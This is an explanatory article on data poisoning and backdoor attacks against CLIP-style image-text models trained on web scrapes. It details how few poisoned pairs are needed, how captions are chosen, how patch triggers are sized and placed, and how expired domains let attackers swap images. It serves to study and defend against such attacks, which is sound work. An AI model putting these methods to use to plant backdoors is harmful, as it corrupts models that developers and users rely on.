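# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on CLIP-style models trained on web-scraped image-text data

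## How image-text models are trained, and what poisoning means

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that learns from pictures and their captions. The type is named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The pictures and captions are collected from the web, often in the hundreds of millions, and nobody reviews them before training. Data poisoning means placing false examples in the training data so that the finished model makes an error the attacker chose.

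*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), which presented the first poisoning and backdoor attacks on CLIP-style models, gives two reasons why developers accept unreviewed data. The first is that it is cheaper. Labelling ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, cost an estimated several million dollars, whereas web captions come free with their pictures. The second is that models trained on noisy web data are more robust, meaning they keep more of their accuracy on unfamiliar test sets than models trained on ImageNet alone. The obvious defence against poisoning is to hire people to check every pair, but that would remove the saving.

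### Two encoders and one loss

The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The text encoder turns a caption into another list of the same length. Carlini and Terzis use a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, as the image encoder and a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as the text encoder. Because the two lists have equal length, they are points in one shared space and can be compared by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their magnitudes. It ranges from −1 to 1. Training raises the similarity between a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" from an arbitrary value to a high one.

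The procedure works on a batch of $N$ pairs at a time. The model computes the similarity $s_{ik}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $k$, which gives a square table with the $N$ original pairs on its diagonal. The contrastive loss is low when each diagonal entry stands well above the other entries in its row and its column. In a slightly simplified notation, the formula that Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give for it is

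$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ki}/\tau)}
$$

Each fraction in the left-hand sum is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch, and each fraction in the right-hand sum is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$. The loss is therefore symmetric between images and captions. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020) had already used a two-way loss for medical images and the texts that describe them, and CLIP simplified that design.

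The temperature $\tau$ divides every similarity before the exponential, so a small $\tau$ turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. CLIP starts with $\tau = 0.07$ and adjusts it during training along with the model's weights.

Suppose there are only two captions, and an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other. Divided by a temperature of 0.07, these become about 4.29 and 1.43, and their exponentials are about 72.7 and 4.2. The probability of the true caption is 72.7 / (72.7 + 4.2), or about 95%. With a temperature of 1, it would be only 55%. The task is harder in real batches, which have many more captions. Carlini and Terzis train with 1,024 pairs per batch, and if the 1,023 other captions all had similarity 0.1, the true caption would get less than 2%. Getting back to 95% would require increasing the similarity gap from 0.2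 to about 0.69 or lowering the temperature to about 0.02.

The formula treats whichever caption arrived with an image as the true one, even if it doesn't describe the image. If the two captions in the example are swapped, the image arrives with the caption at similarity 0.1. The probability of the designated caption is then about 0.05, and the image's term in the loss rises from roughly 0.06 to 2.9. A false pair therefore produces a stronger correction than a correct pair that the model already matches well, and this correction pushes the image and the false caption together. It may move the image's embedding, the caption's embedding or both, which complicates the attacker's work.

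### From embeddings to labels

The trained model outputs only similarity scores between images and texts. Practitioners use one of two methods to get a class label from these scores, and attack studies report results for both.

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and passes the descriptions through the text encoder once. The image encoder then embeds a new picture, and the predicted class is the one whose description has the most similar embedding. Wording affects the result, so CLIP inserts each class name into 80 templates instead of a single sentence. For the class "basketball", one template produces "a toy basketball".

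A linear probe does not use the text encoder. The user freezes the image encoder, runs labelled images through it and trains a linear classifier on the resulting embeddings. Carlini and Terzis use 50,000 random ImageNet training images for this. The probe's labels are clean, and in their threat model the attacker has no access to its training data or algorithm. If a probe on a poisoned model still predicts the attacker's label, the fault must therefore lie in the image embeddings.

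### The datasets

OpenAI has not released the data used to train the original CLIP. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company searched for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, for a total of about 400 million. Outside researchers have to use substitute datasets, three of which recur in poisoning experiments.

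Conceptual Captions, or CC3M, is the smallest. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, extracted it from billions of web pages, and its training set holds 3,318,333 pairs. The captions began as alt-text, the short description of an image that a web page provides for readers who cannot see it. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes a fully automatic pipeline. Filters on image size, shape and adult content discard more than 65% of the candidates, and text filters keep only 3% of those that reach them. Image classifiers then label each picture, and the pipeline drops the pair if no word of the caption matches a label, which removes around 60% of what remains. The next step replaces proper names with general terms, so that a named former Miss World on the red carpet becomes "actor on the red carpet". A final filter keeps only concepts with more than 100 mentions.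 CC3M is fairly clean for a scraped dataset. The classifier check might well have removed a blatantly false caption, but Carlini and Terzis add their poisoned pairs to the finished dataset, after this check.

The next dataset in size comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015) describes a collection of about 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos that users uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. The collection leaves out items that users had marked as screenshots or "other", with no other specific filtering. For its own experiments, OpenAI kept only the photographs with a natural-language title or description in English, about 15% of the whole (14,829,396, according to OpenAI's *The YFCC100M Subset*). Later papers call this the "15-million YFCC subset". The text is whatever the photographer typed, and no selection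 step compares it with the picture.

LAION-400M, from the non-profit research organisation LAION, is the public dataset closest in size to CLIP's own training data. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted every image tag with alt-text, downloaded the images, and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or an image smaller than 5 kilobytes. They also removed duplicates with the same address and text. Then they scored the remaining pairs with OpenAI's CLIP and dropped those with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. A pair at 0.1, like the wrong caption in the worked example, would have been dropped. But the filter is itself a CLIP-style model, and it was meant to remove noise, not to stop attackers who knew about it.

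These collections circulate mainly as lists of image links with captions or other metadata. A user who downloads CC3M gets text files with a caption and an image address on each line, as Google's *Conceptual Captions* repository explains. Schuhmann and colleagues released 400 million addresses with metadata, plus a tool that can fetch 100 million images in 20 hours on a single machine. Thomee and colleagues first distributed YFCC100M as a 12.5-gigabyte archive of metadata with links to Flickr, though they were also uploading the photographs to cloud storage so that the collection would stay intact. OpenAI's subset is a list of photo identifiers that points into that archive. LAION (2024) counts 5,526,641,167 pairs in its revised five-billion-pair dataset, each consisting of a text and a link. The maintainers fix the captions when they compile the list, but the images depend on what the addresses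 return when somebody downloads them to train a model.

### What counts as poisoning

An attacker adds a set of poisoned pairs to a clean dataset, and the victim trains on the combined data as usual. An older kind of attack aims to ruin the model. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, calls this indiscriminate poisoning and cites a spam filter that earlier researchers reduced to chance by modifying 1% of its training data. A developer would notice a ruined model at once. The attacks on CLIP-style models leave overall performance intact and aim to cause an error the developer has no reason to look for.

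Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one particular image. The attacker chooses the image and an incorrect label in advance, such as a certain photograph of a dog and the label "basketball". The attack succeeds if the trained model gives that photograph that label. Other photographs of dogs should be unaffected.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch, and a target label. The attack succeeds if the trained model gives that label to any image containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the same image gets its usual label.

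Targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples, though similar terms are used for all three. An adversarial example is a test input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model trained on unpoisoned data misclassifies it. The attacker does not change the training data or the model. In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data and leaves the test image unmodified. A backdoor attack requires both false image-text pairs in the training data and a trigger in the test input. Inspecting test inputs for tampering may therefore help against adversarial examples and backdoors, but not against targeted poisoning.

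Researchers judge an attack by two numbers, clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary images, which a successful attack leaves roughly unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the target label, but what counts as an attempt depends on the attack. For a backdoor, each image with the trigger is an attempt, so a single poisoned model can supply thousands. Targeted poisoning concerns one image, so each trained model is an attempt. Carlini and Terzis, for example, train 32 models and count how many give the attacker's label. A 40% success rate can therefore mean that one backdoored model fails on 40% of images with the trigger, or that a targeted poisoning attack has a 40% chance of causing the one error the attacker wanted.

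That second kind of measurement takes so much compute that experiments stay small, and small models are not very accurate. Carlini and Terzis needed roughly 100 GPU-hours to train each model on CC3M and 600 on the YFCC subset. A ResNet-50 trained on the YFCC subset with *OpenCLIP*, an open-source implementation of CLIP, reaches 32.7% accuracy on ImageNet, and OpenAI's own training code gets 31.3%. Models at this scale therefore misclassify about two in three photographs even without an attack. These ordinary errors seldom count as attack successes, because an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the one label out of 1,000 that the attacker chose. But when poisoning leaves a model's accuracy on clean images unchanged, that accuracy was low to begin with.

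### Three attackers

Papers on CLIP backdoors describe attackers with quite different capabilities, and much of the literature discusses their results together. Which results apply to a web scrape depends on what the attacker can do.

Some attackers control both images and captions. Anyone with a web page can publish a picture with alt-text they wrote, and a crawler may collect both. Carlini and Terzis assume this kind of attacker, who can add a small number of arbitrary image-caption pairs to the training data but can't control how the victim trains the model.

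Other attackers control only the images. The published list fixes the captions, so someone who takes over a listed address, for example by buying an expired domain, can change the picture there but not its caption in the dataset. Huang and colleagues consider images generally more practical to poison than captions in web-scale data for this sort of reason. An attacker can still create a false pair by finding addresses whose captions already mention the target label and putting the wrong picture there. The attacker can also keep a picture that matches its caption and add only the trigger, so that a photograph captioned as a basketball still shows a basketball, but with a patch in the corner. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because a person who checked the caption against the picture would find nothing false.

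A third group of attackers controls the training itself. They choose the data and the objective function, train or alter a model until the backdoor works, and then publish the weights for others to download. Huang and colleagues call this training manipulation and separate it from data poisoning, where the defender keeps full control of the training process. Training manipulation threatens anyone who builds on a downloaded model. Its success rates don't show whether a scrape is safe to train on, because the attacker doesn't need to get poisoned pairs past a crawler or a filter, and those pairs don't have to compete with millions of honest ones. Only attackers who work through images and captions, or through images alone, poison a scrape.

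### The rates that earlier attacks needed

Poisoning is much older than CLIP, and earlier studies had settled on a rough estimate of how much of the training data an attacker must poison. In supervised learning, where every training example is labeled, the easiest method is to mislabel some examples, but people who review the labels can spot it. Researchers therefore turned to clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels and subtly change the images' pixels. These typically needed about 1% of the training data. Carlini cites one that modified 500 of the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, to misclassify a single test image. He adds that poisoning studies had used 1% as their working figure for more than ten years. Huang and colleagues give a range of 1% to 10% for supervised backdoors.

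Carlini then brought the figure down to 0.1% for semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled set. The attacker there cannot attach a label to anything, so the attack makes the model do it. It begins with a labelled image $x'$ of the target class and the image $x^*$ that the attacker wants misclassified, and inserts a series of blends between them into the unlabelled data:

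$$
x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1
$$

Semi-supervised methods predict labels for unlabelled images and then train on those predictions. The blend nearest to $x'$ correctly gets the target label. The next blend looks almost the same, so it gets the label too, and this continues along the chain until $x^*$ is given the target label. The attack needs many images because each blend has to be close to the last. Carlini also found that more accurate semi-supervised methods were easier to poison, so better training alone seemed unlikely to solve the problem.

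Someone attacking a CLIP-style model does not need such a chain, because the caption is part of the training data and an attacker who controls it can write the false description directly. Still, the old percentages made attacks on web-scale datasets look difficult. Poisoning 1% of CC3M means controlling about 33,000 pairs, and 0.1% means about 3,300. For a dataset of 400 million pairs, the figures are 4 million and 400,000. Carlini and Terzis thought it unrealistic that anyone could modify millions of images, so they studied attackers who could modify 100 to 10,000 times fewer.

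Converting a poisoning percentage into a count assumes that an attack needs a fixed share of the dataset rather than a fixed number of examples. If that is true, every clean image-text pair a developer adds increases the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs, and the largest scrapes are the safest. If an attack instead needs a fixed number of examples, a larger scrape offers no protection and takes in more pages that someone could have tampered with.

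## Targeted poisoning: changing how one image is classified

Carlini and Terzis presented their attack at ICLR 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and claimed no new technique for it. They took the procedure that earlier researchers had used to mislabel images in supervised learning and applied it to captions. The attacker picks a photograph $x'$, say of a dog, and a target label, say "basketball". The attacker then collects captions about basketballs, which form the caption set, and attaches each of them to the same photograph:

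$$
\mathcal{P} = \{(x', c) : c \in \text{caption set}\}
$$

The poison count equals the number of captions, so the attacker controls it by making the set larger or smaller.

Duplicate-removal software can miss a poisoned photograph even when it appears dozens of times. LAION's rule, for example, dropped only pairs with the same address and the same text, so it would have kept copies with different captions. Adding tiny random noise to each copy also defeats a check for identical images. Carlini and Terzis say the noise doesn't weaken the attack, but they give no figures.

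### Two sources of captions

The simpler way to build the caption set is to search the training data for every caption that contains the label. This finds suitable captions, such as "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team", but also unsuitable ones, such as a caption that describes a basketball hoop with no net on the side of a rural home rather than a ball. Carlini and Terzis found that the attack still works because most of the captions fit.

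The other source of captions is the set of 80 templates that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification. The attacker fills in the label and pairs the photograph with "a photo of a basketball", "a toy basketball" and so on. Training then pulls the photograph towards the same texts that the classifier will later compare it with. The attacker has to know which wording the victim will use, and the advantage should disappear with a linear probe, which uses no text. With only 80 templates, an attack with 512 poisoned pairs has to use each one about six times.

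Carlini and Terzis don't report separate success rates for the two sources, so their experiment doesn't show which is better. Both remain standard, and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which proposes a defence, lists the same two.

There can be too few existing captions for an attacker to reuse. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that in a collection of one million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 usable captions. Many captions also mostly describe a background that has little to do with the class. Yao and colleagues therefore rank captions by how well the background fits the target label and use a neural network to generate more that fit well. They report success rates of up to 95.83% and say that their captions work better than ones copied unchanged. The shortage matters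 little to an attacker who needs only three captions, but it could limit one who needs hundreds for an uncommon label.

### How hard a false pair pulls

In the earlier example with two swapped captions, let the image be the dog photograph. Its similarity is 0.3 with a caption about a dog but only 0.1 with the basketball caption it arrived with, so at a temperature of 0.07 the false caption starts at a probability of about 0.05 and a loss of about 2.9. The slope of the loss shows how strongly training will try to change this. If $s$ is the similarity between the image and the caption it arrived with, and $p$ is that caption's probability, then

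$$
\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}
$$

For the false pair, the slope has a magnitude of about 0.95 / 0.07, or 13.5. For the same photograph with its dog caption, $p$ is about 0.95 and the slope is only about 0.8, so the false pair has about 17 times as strong an effect on training. This effect weakens as the model learns the false pair. When both similarities reach 0.2, the probability is 50%, and any further change in the same direction makes "basketball" the better match. Once the two similarities have swapped values, the loss is back to about 0.06 and the pair has almost no effect.

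In a realistic batch, this difference appears only after the model has learned to match correct pairs. With 1,024 captions and a temperature of 0.07, even the correct caption gets a probability below 2%, so correct and false pairs affect the model about equally. If the temperature has fallen to 0.02, the slope of the loss is about 2 for the correct pair and 50 for the false one.

Clean pairs have another advantage early in training because they reinforce each other. Thousands of dog photographs with dog captions change the weights in similar directions, whereas a dog photograph captioned as a basketball has no similar pairs to reinforce it. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) observed that the similarity between image and caption initially rises more slowly for poisoned pairs than for clean ones.

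### Moving the image or moving the caption

In supervised learning, the classes are fixed outputs of the model. If someone labels an image of a dog "basketball", the model can fit that example only by mapping the image to that class. In a CLIP-style model, the caption is also an input, so the model can fit a mismatched pair by changing how the text encoder embeds the caption.

Write $f_\theta(a)$ for the embedding of image $a$, where $\theta$ stands for the image encoder's weights, and $g_\phi(b)$ for the embedding of caption $b$, where $\phi$ stands for the text encoder's weights. Training on a false pair has to raise the inner product $\langle f_\theta(a), g_\phi(b)\rangle$. It can do this by changing $\theta$ so that the image moves towards the caption, by changing $\phi$ so that the caption moves towards the image, or by a mixture of the two. (Carlini and Terzis write "minimize" for this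 inner product when they list the options. This is a slip, since their own description of the training objective correctly says that it maximises the product for true pairs.)

Only the first option reliably helps the attacker. If the text encoder moves the embedding of one odd caption about a child with a basketball into the region of dog photographs, the loss for that pair falls. But the embeddings of the photograph and of "a photo of a basketball" haven't moved, so the classifier still labels the photograph "dog". Even if the photograph's embedding does move, it has to land where a classifier that the attacker doesn't control will label it "basketball". An attacker who would accept an error in either the image or the text could ignore this problem.

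Carlini and Terzis address this by varying the captions. If one photograph is paired with 50 different basketball captions, the model could fit the pairs by moving 50 text embeddings, but clean basketball pictures with similar captions would pull many of them back. Moving the photograph's single embedding also fits all 50 pairs and is easier. The attacker wants this solution, though the model could still learn the harder one.

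This argument is plausible, but Carlini and Terzis don't test it by comparing a varied caption set with a single repeated caption. It is also weakest for their most striking result, which used only three captions. Their linear-probe results indicate that the image embedding moved, but later studies that measured both encoders reached different conclusions about which one poisoning affects more.

### Three pairs in three million

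For each attack, Carlini and Terzis chose a random photograph from CC3M's validation set and a random ImageNet class as the target label. Validation images are kept out of training, so the training data had no correct caption for the photograph to counteract the false ones. They added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs to CC3M or to the 15-million-image subset of YFCC, then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder for 30 epochs. Several targeted attacks can be tested on one model, so they poisoned several images in each run and needed only 32 models in total.

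With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in CC3M, the zero-shot classifier gave the target image the attacker's label 40% of the time. With 15 among the 15 million in the YFCC subset, the rate was 20%. A random guess among the 1,000 classes would match the attacker's label 0.1% of the time. Carlini's earlier attack on semi-supervised learning had to poison a share of the training data about 1,000 times as large.

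The two percentages are imprecise. If each comes from 32 attempts, the standard errors are about 9 and 7 percentage points, respectively. Both attacks poisoned one pair in a million, but the datasets differ in more than size, so these figures alone don't show how success changes as a dataset grows.

The linear probe failed exactly when the zero-shot classifier failed, so displaced captions alone cannot explain the errors. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean model.

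Later experiments confirm that the attack works, though mostly with many more poisoned pairs than the original. Yang and colleagues trained on one million pairs from CC3M and attacked 16 photographs in a single run, with 50 captions each. The model gave the attacker's label to 15 of the 16 (93.75%). Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, used a poison rate of 0.05% and got the same success rate on both one million and three million pairs, but 62.5% on two other captioned datasets, COCO and Visual Genome. In the tests of *TraceGuard* (2026), two defences each lowered the success rate of a targeted attack by 100 percentage points, so the undefended attack must have succeeded every time. An attacker with a few dozen pairs per image can therefore expect to succeed, but the evidence that three pairs are enough still comes mainly from the original experiment.

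### Does the model memorise the false pairs?

Carlini and Terzis attribute the attack's success to overfitting. Neural networks fit their training examples more closely than new ones, and the difference is larger for contrastive models than for supervised classifiers. If they are right, the model memorises the false pairs without needing to learn a general rule from them.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured memorisation in CLIP-style models directly. They compare a model $f$ whose training data include a certain pair with a model $g$ whose data do not. For each model they compute an alignment score $A$, which is the similarity between image $I$ and caption $T$ minus the average similarity of each to unrelated captions and images. The memorisation score is the difference:

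$$
\text{CLIPMem}(I,T) = A(f,I,T) - A(g,I,T)
$$

An easy pair has high alignment in both models, so its memorisation score is low. Wang and colleagues trained on COCO and shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs used to train only $f$. The shuffled pairs scored 0.586 on average, against 0.440 for the others, as the overfitting account predicts. But each shuffled image had one random wrong caption, and the experiment didn't test whether the model then gave the image a particular wrong label.

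Wang and colleagues also found that training with five captions per image instead of one lowered the average score from 0.438 to 0.423. Those captions were all written for the image they accompanied, unlike an attacker's, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker should avoid varied captions. The attacker also doesn't need the model to memorise any one sentence, as long as the photograph ends up near the target label however the user words that label.

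It is less clear how often the model must see the false pairs. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that an attack works only if the model trains on them consistently. In 2024, Yang and colleagues wrote that training on them once can be enough, and reported that at a poison rate of 0.01%, poisoned pairs became inseparable from clean ones after one epoch. Part of the disagreement may come from counting in epochs, because a photograph with 50 captions is shown to the model 50 times in a single epoch. The three-pair attack shows its photograph 90 times over 30 epochs, among roughly 100 million pairs in all.

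If the model memorises, the error might be confined to the exact file that the attacker used. That matters in practice because websites routinely resize and compress photographs. Carlini and Terzis didn't test what a poisoned model predicts for near copies of the target image. They do report that training on slightly noisy copies still changes the prediction for the original, so the effect must extend at least a little way around each copy. CLIP training also normally crops images at random, so the model rarely sees exactly the same picture twice.

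Stronger alterations during training weaken the attack. Yang and colleagues trained on 100,000 pairs, 15 of them poisoned. When they randomly cropped, flipped, recoloured and blurred the images and also swapped, deleted and replaced words in the captions, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 12.5%. This suggests that the false association depends partly on details of the image or the caption, but it doesn't show which. The tests also used the original photograph rather than an altered copy.

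There is better evidence that the effect spreads to new captions. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP model on data that paired one photograph of an aeroplane with captions about sheep. When they searched with sheep captions that weren't in the training data, the photograph appeared in the top ten results for 96.8% of them, compared with 3.2% in the baseline. The model had therefore linked the photograph to sheep in general, not just to the captions it was trained on. When they paired the sheep captions with many different aeroplane photographs, the error also spread to new images. For 93.6% of the new captions, the top ten included an aeroplane photograph that the model had never seen, compared with 20% in the baseline. This second attack used 125 poisoned pairs, or 0.08% of the fine-tuning data.

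## Backdoors: making any image with a trigger misclassified

Unlike targeted poisoning, which affects one photograph picked in advance, a backdoor works on any photograph that carries the trigger, including ones taken years later. Carlini and Terzis get from one attack to the other with a single change. The attacker still collects captions about the target label, but now attaches them to many different photographs and pastes the same small patch onto each one:

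$$
(x_1 \oplus bd,\; c_1),\quad (x_2 \oplus bd,\; c_2),\quad \dots,\quad (x_n \oplus bd,\; c_n)
$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are different ordinary images, $c_1$ to $c_n$ are captions from the caption set, $bd$ is the patch, and $\oplus$ means overlaying the patch on the image. The patch is a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard that covers about 0.5% of the model's 224 × 224 input image.

### Why the model learns the patch

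Suppose an attacker adds 300 poisoned pairs, each with the trigger patch in the photograph and a basketball caption, and ten of the photographs happen to show dogs. If the clean data contain 30,000 dog photographs with dog captions, only about one dog photograph in 3,000 has a basketball caption, so dogs remain good evidence for dog captions. The patch, however, always appears with a basketball caption, and it is the only thing the poisoned photographs have in common, so nothing else in them predicts the caption.

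A model that links the patch to basketballs lowers its loss on all 300 poisoned pairs. Without that link, it would have to memorise 300 unrelated photographs. A patched dog and a patched bridge push the weights in a similar direction, and no clean pair counteracts this because no clean image has the patch. These consistent updates make up for the rarity of poisoned pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million and 1,024 pairs per batch, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair.

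A backdoor still needs far more poisoned pairs than targeted poisoning, which sometimes worked with three. A targeted attack can work by getting the model to memorise one photograph, but a backdoor has to work on images the model has never seen.

### Three hundred pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis tested the attack on CC3M, with the checkerboard in the upper left corner of both the poisoned and test images. Because they allowed only one backdoor per model, they trained 32 models at each of three poison rates, for a total of 96 models and roughly 10,000 GPU-hours. At a poison rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs in 3 million, the zero-shot classifier gave the target label about 50% of the time.

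The paper's text gives the lowest of the three rates as 0.0005%, or 15 pairs, but the accompanying figure starts at 0.005%, or 150 pairs. The text probably has an extra zero, so it isn't reliable evidence that 15 pairs can plant a backdoor.

Later studies got much higher success rates from similar numbers of poisoned pairs. Huang and colleagues report 100% at the same poison rate of 0.01%, which was about 230 pairs because many of CC3M's links had expired and they could download only 2.3 million pairs. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) reports 98.1% with 300 poisoned pairs out of 3 million, and 95.26% with 75.

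The captions may explain part of the gap. Carlini and Terzis built their backdoors using only captions from the training data, so that the attack would not depend on knowing the victim's prompts. The two later studies used template captions such as "a photo of a banana", which are close or identical to the texts a zero-shot classifier compares images with. Bansal and colleagues also trained for 64 epochs instead of 30, with batches of 128 pairs instead of 1,024. None of the three studies varied these choices one at a time. The 50% figure is therefore best read as the result for one training recipe and an attacker who doesn't know how the victim will word the labels.

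### The backdoor z-score

Thirty-two models per setting was too expensive for experiments with many settings, so Carlini and Terzis devised a measure that varies less from model to model and needs only eight. The backdoor z-score describes how much more alike two images become when both carry the trigger. In their paper it reads

$$
z = \frac{\text{Mean}\big[\langle f(u \oplus bd), f(v \oplus bd)\rangle\big] - \text{Mean}\big[\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle\big]}{\text{Var}\big[\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle\big]}
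$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and both means run over pairs of images $u$ and $v$ from the dataset. Two random clean images have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in their model, and the values for many such pairs follow a normal curve. After poisoning at 0.01%, two images with the patch have a similarity of 0.78. Carlini and Terzis describe this as five standard deviations above what one would expect.

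The printed formula divides the difference between the means by the variance, but the denominator should be the standard deviation, as in an ordinary z-score. The values that Carlini and Terzis report only make sense on that reading. The difference is 0.68, so if that is five standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 0.136 and the variance is about 0.0185. Dividing by the variance would give roughly 37 instead of five. On a normal curve, two clean images would be five standard deviations more similar than average by chance about once in 3.5 million pairs.

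They justify the measure by showing that the likelihood of two images belonging to the same class rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. From this they conclude that the z-score directly measures attack success. That conclusion is too strong, because the formula includes no caption or label. A high z-score means that the embeddings of triggered images are close together, but they could be far from the target label. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, where both were measured, a z-score of five corresponded to a success rate of only about 50%.

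### Where the patch goes and how big it must be

Carlini and Terzis expected a patch always placed in the same corner to be easier to learn than one that moves around. To test this, they trained 80 models, eight for each combination of five poison rates (from 0.0025% to 0.05%) and both placements.

With 75 poisoned pairs, the lowest of these rates, a fixed patch worked better than random placement, as expected. The fixed patch gave a z-score of 2.5 on test images with the patch in the same corner, which is a similarity of about 0.44 if clean pairs have the same mean and spread as above. Randomly placed patches gave a z-score of almost zero. Above about 300 pairs, random placement worked better, because extra pairs made it far more effective but helped the fixed patch only a little. Random placement also produced a backdoor that worked equally well wherever the patch appeared in the test image,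 while a model trained on corner patches responded less to patches elsewhere.

Carlini and Terzis call the reversal surprising and don't explain it. Part of the reason may be how many positions the patches cover. A 224 × 224 image has room for 196 separate 16 × 16 patches, so 75 randomly placed patches leave most positions empty, while 1,500 put an average of seven or eight in each. Examples in so many places may teach the model to recognise the pattern anywhere in the image, rather than only in one corner. This can't be the whole explanation, because a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 applies the same filters at every position and shouldn't need separate examples for each.

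The crossover at 300 pairs may also be specific to Carlini and Terzis's training recipe. They found that random placement did nothing with 75 pairs, but Bansal and colleagues placed their patch at random and reached 95.26% with the same number. Either way, the 50% result came from fixed placement, which Carlini and Terzis later found was weaker than random placement at larger poison counts.

The choice also depends on how the attacker plans to use the backdoor. Someone who edits image files can put a patch in the same corner every time, but someone who puts a sticker on an object can't control where it will appear in a photograph and needs a trigger that works anywhere. Cropping can also remove a patch in a corner. According to *BadCLIP++* (2026), this is why an earlier attack called BadCLIP, which optimises the pixels of its patch, puts the patch in the centre of the image.

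Carlini and Terzis also varied the patch size, again training eight models per size, with the poison rate fixed at 0.0025% (75 poisoned pairs). Patches of 2 × 2 pixels failed. The attack began to work at 4 × 4, about 0.03% of the image, and showed statistically significant improvement up to 16 × 16. Larger patches brought no significant gain, and the success rate may have started to fall at 32 × 32. An attacker who can insert more poisoned pairs might succeed with a smaller patch.

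These sizes are measured after the training software shrinks the image. On a web photograph 896 pixels square, a patch would have to measure 64 × 64 pixels to end up at 16 × 16, and an 8 × 8 patch would shrink to the 2 × 2 that failed. The 64 × 64 patch is small relative to the photograph, but a person looking at the photograph would see it.

### What happens inside the model

Bansal and colleagues measured how far a trigger moves an image's embedding. They took 500 clean ImageNet images, made a triggered copy of each and averaged the distance between original and copy. For this test they used a blended trigger, which covers the whole image with faint noise, and not a patch. Their distance is $d = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\cos\theta$ is the cosine similarity. Rearranging gives

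$$
\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{d}{2}
$$

In a model trained on clean data, the distance was 0.4, a similarity of 0.80, so the noise changes the embedding somewhat but leaves it close to the original's. In the poisoned model, the distance was 1.62, a similarity of only 0.19. That is not much above the 0.1 that Carlini and Terzis found between two unrelated photographs in their own model. The poisoned model's embedding of a triggered dog photograph therefore has almost no similarity to that of the original, even though four-fifths of every pixel value still comes from the original.

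The triggered images form their own cluster, separate from pictures of the target class. With "banana" as the target label, Bansal and colleagues found that clean photographs of bananas stayed with the other clean images, at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered ones (a similarity of 0.25). Huang and colleagues saw the same clustering with a patch trigger and based a detection method on it.

A model can label an image "banana" even if the image's embedding is far from that of every banana photograph, because a zero-shot classifier compares images only with texts. Two images that each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the same caption can have any similarity with each other from −0.82 to 1. The training loss pulls the triggered images towards captions about bananas, but no term in it compares them directly with photographs of bananas.

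A linear probe, by contrast, learns what a banana is from the embeddings of clean banana photographs, so it might not recognise the triggered cluster as bananas. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor can fool the zero-shot classifier without affecting the linear probe. They never saw this with targeted poisoning, and they did not explain it. Linear probes do not reliably protect against backdoors, though. Bansal and colleagues trained one on a model poisoned with 1,500 patched pairs, and it gave the target label to 89.81% of triggered images.

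He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, looked for the parts of the image encoder that respond to the trigger. They split each image's embedding into contributions from the encoder's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, and its multilayer perceptrons, which process the result. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads in the last layer, while triggers that cover the whole image mainly affected the perceptrons in several late layers. Some heads in the last layer were unaffected, and some kept specialised roles such as representing colour or location.

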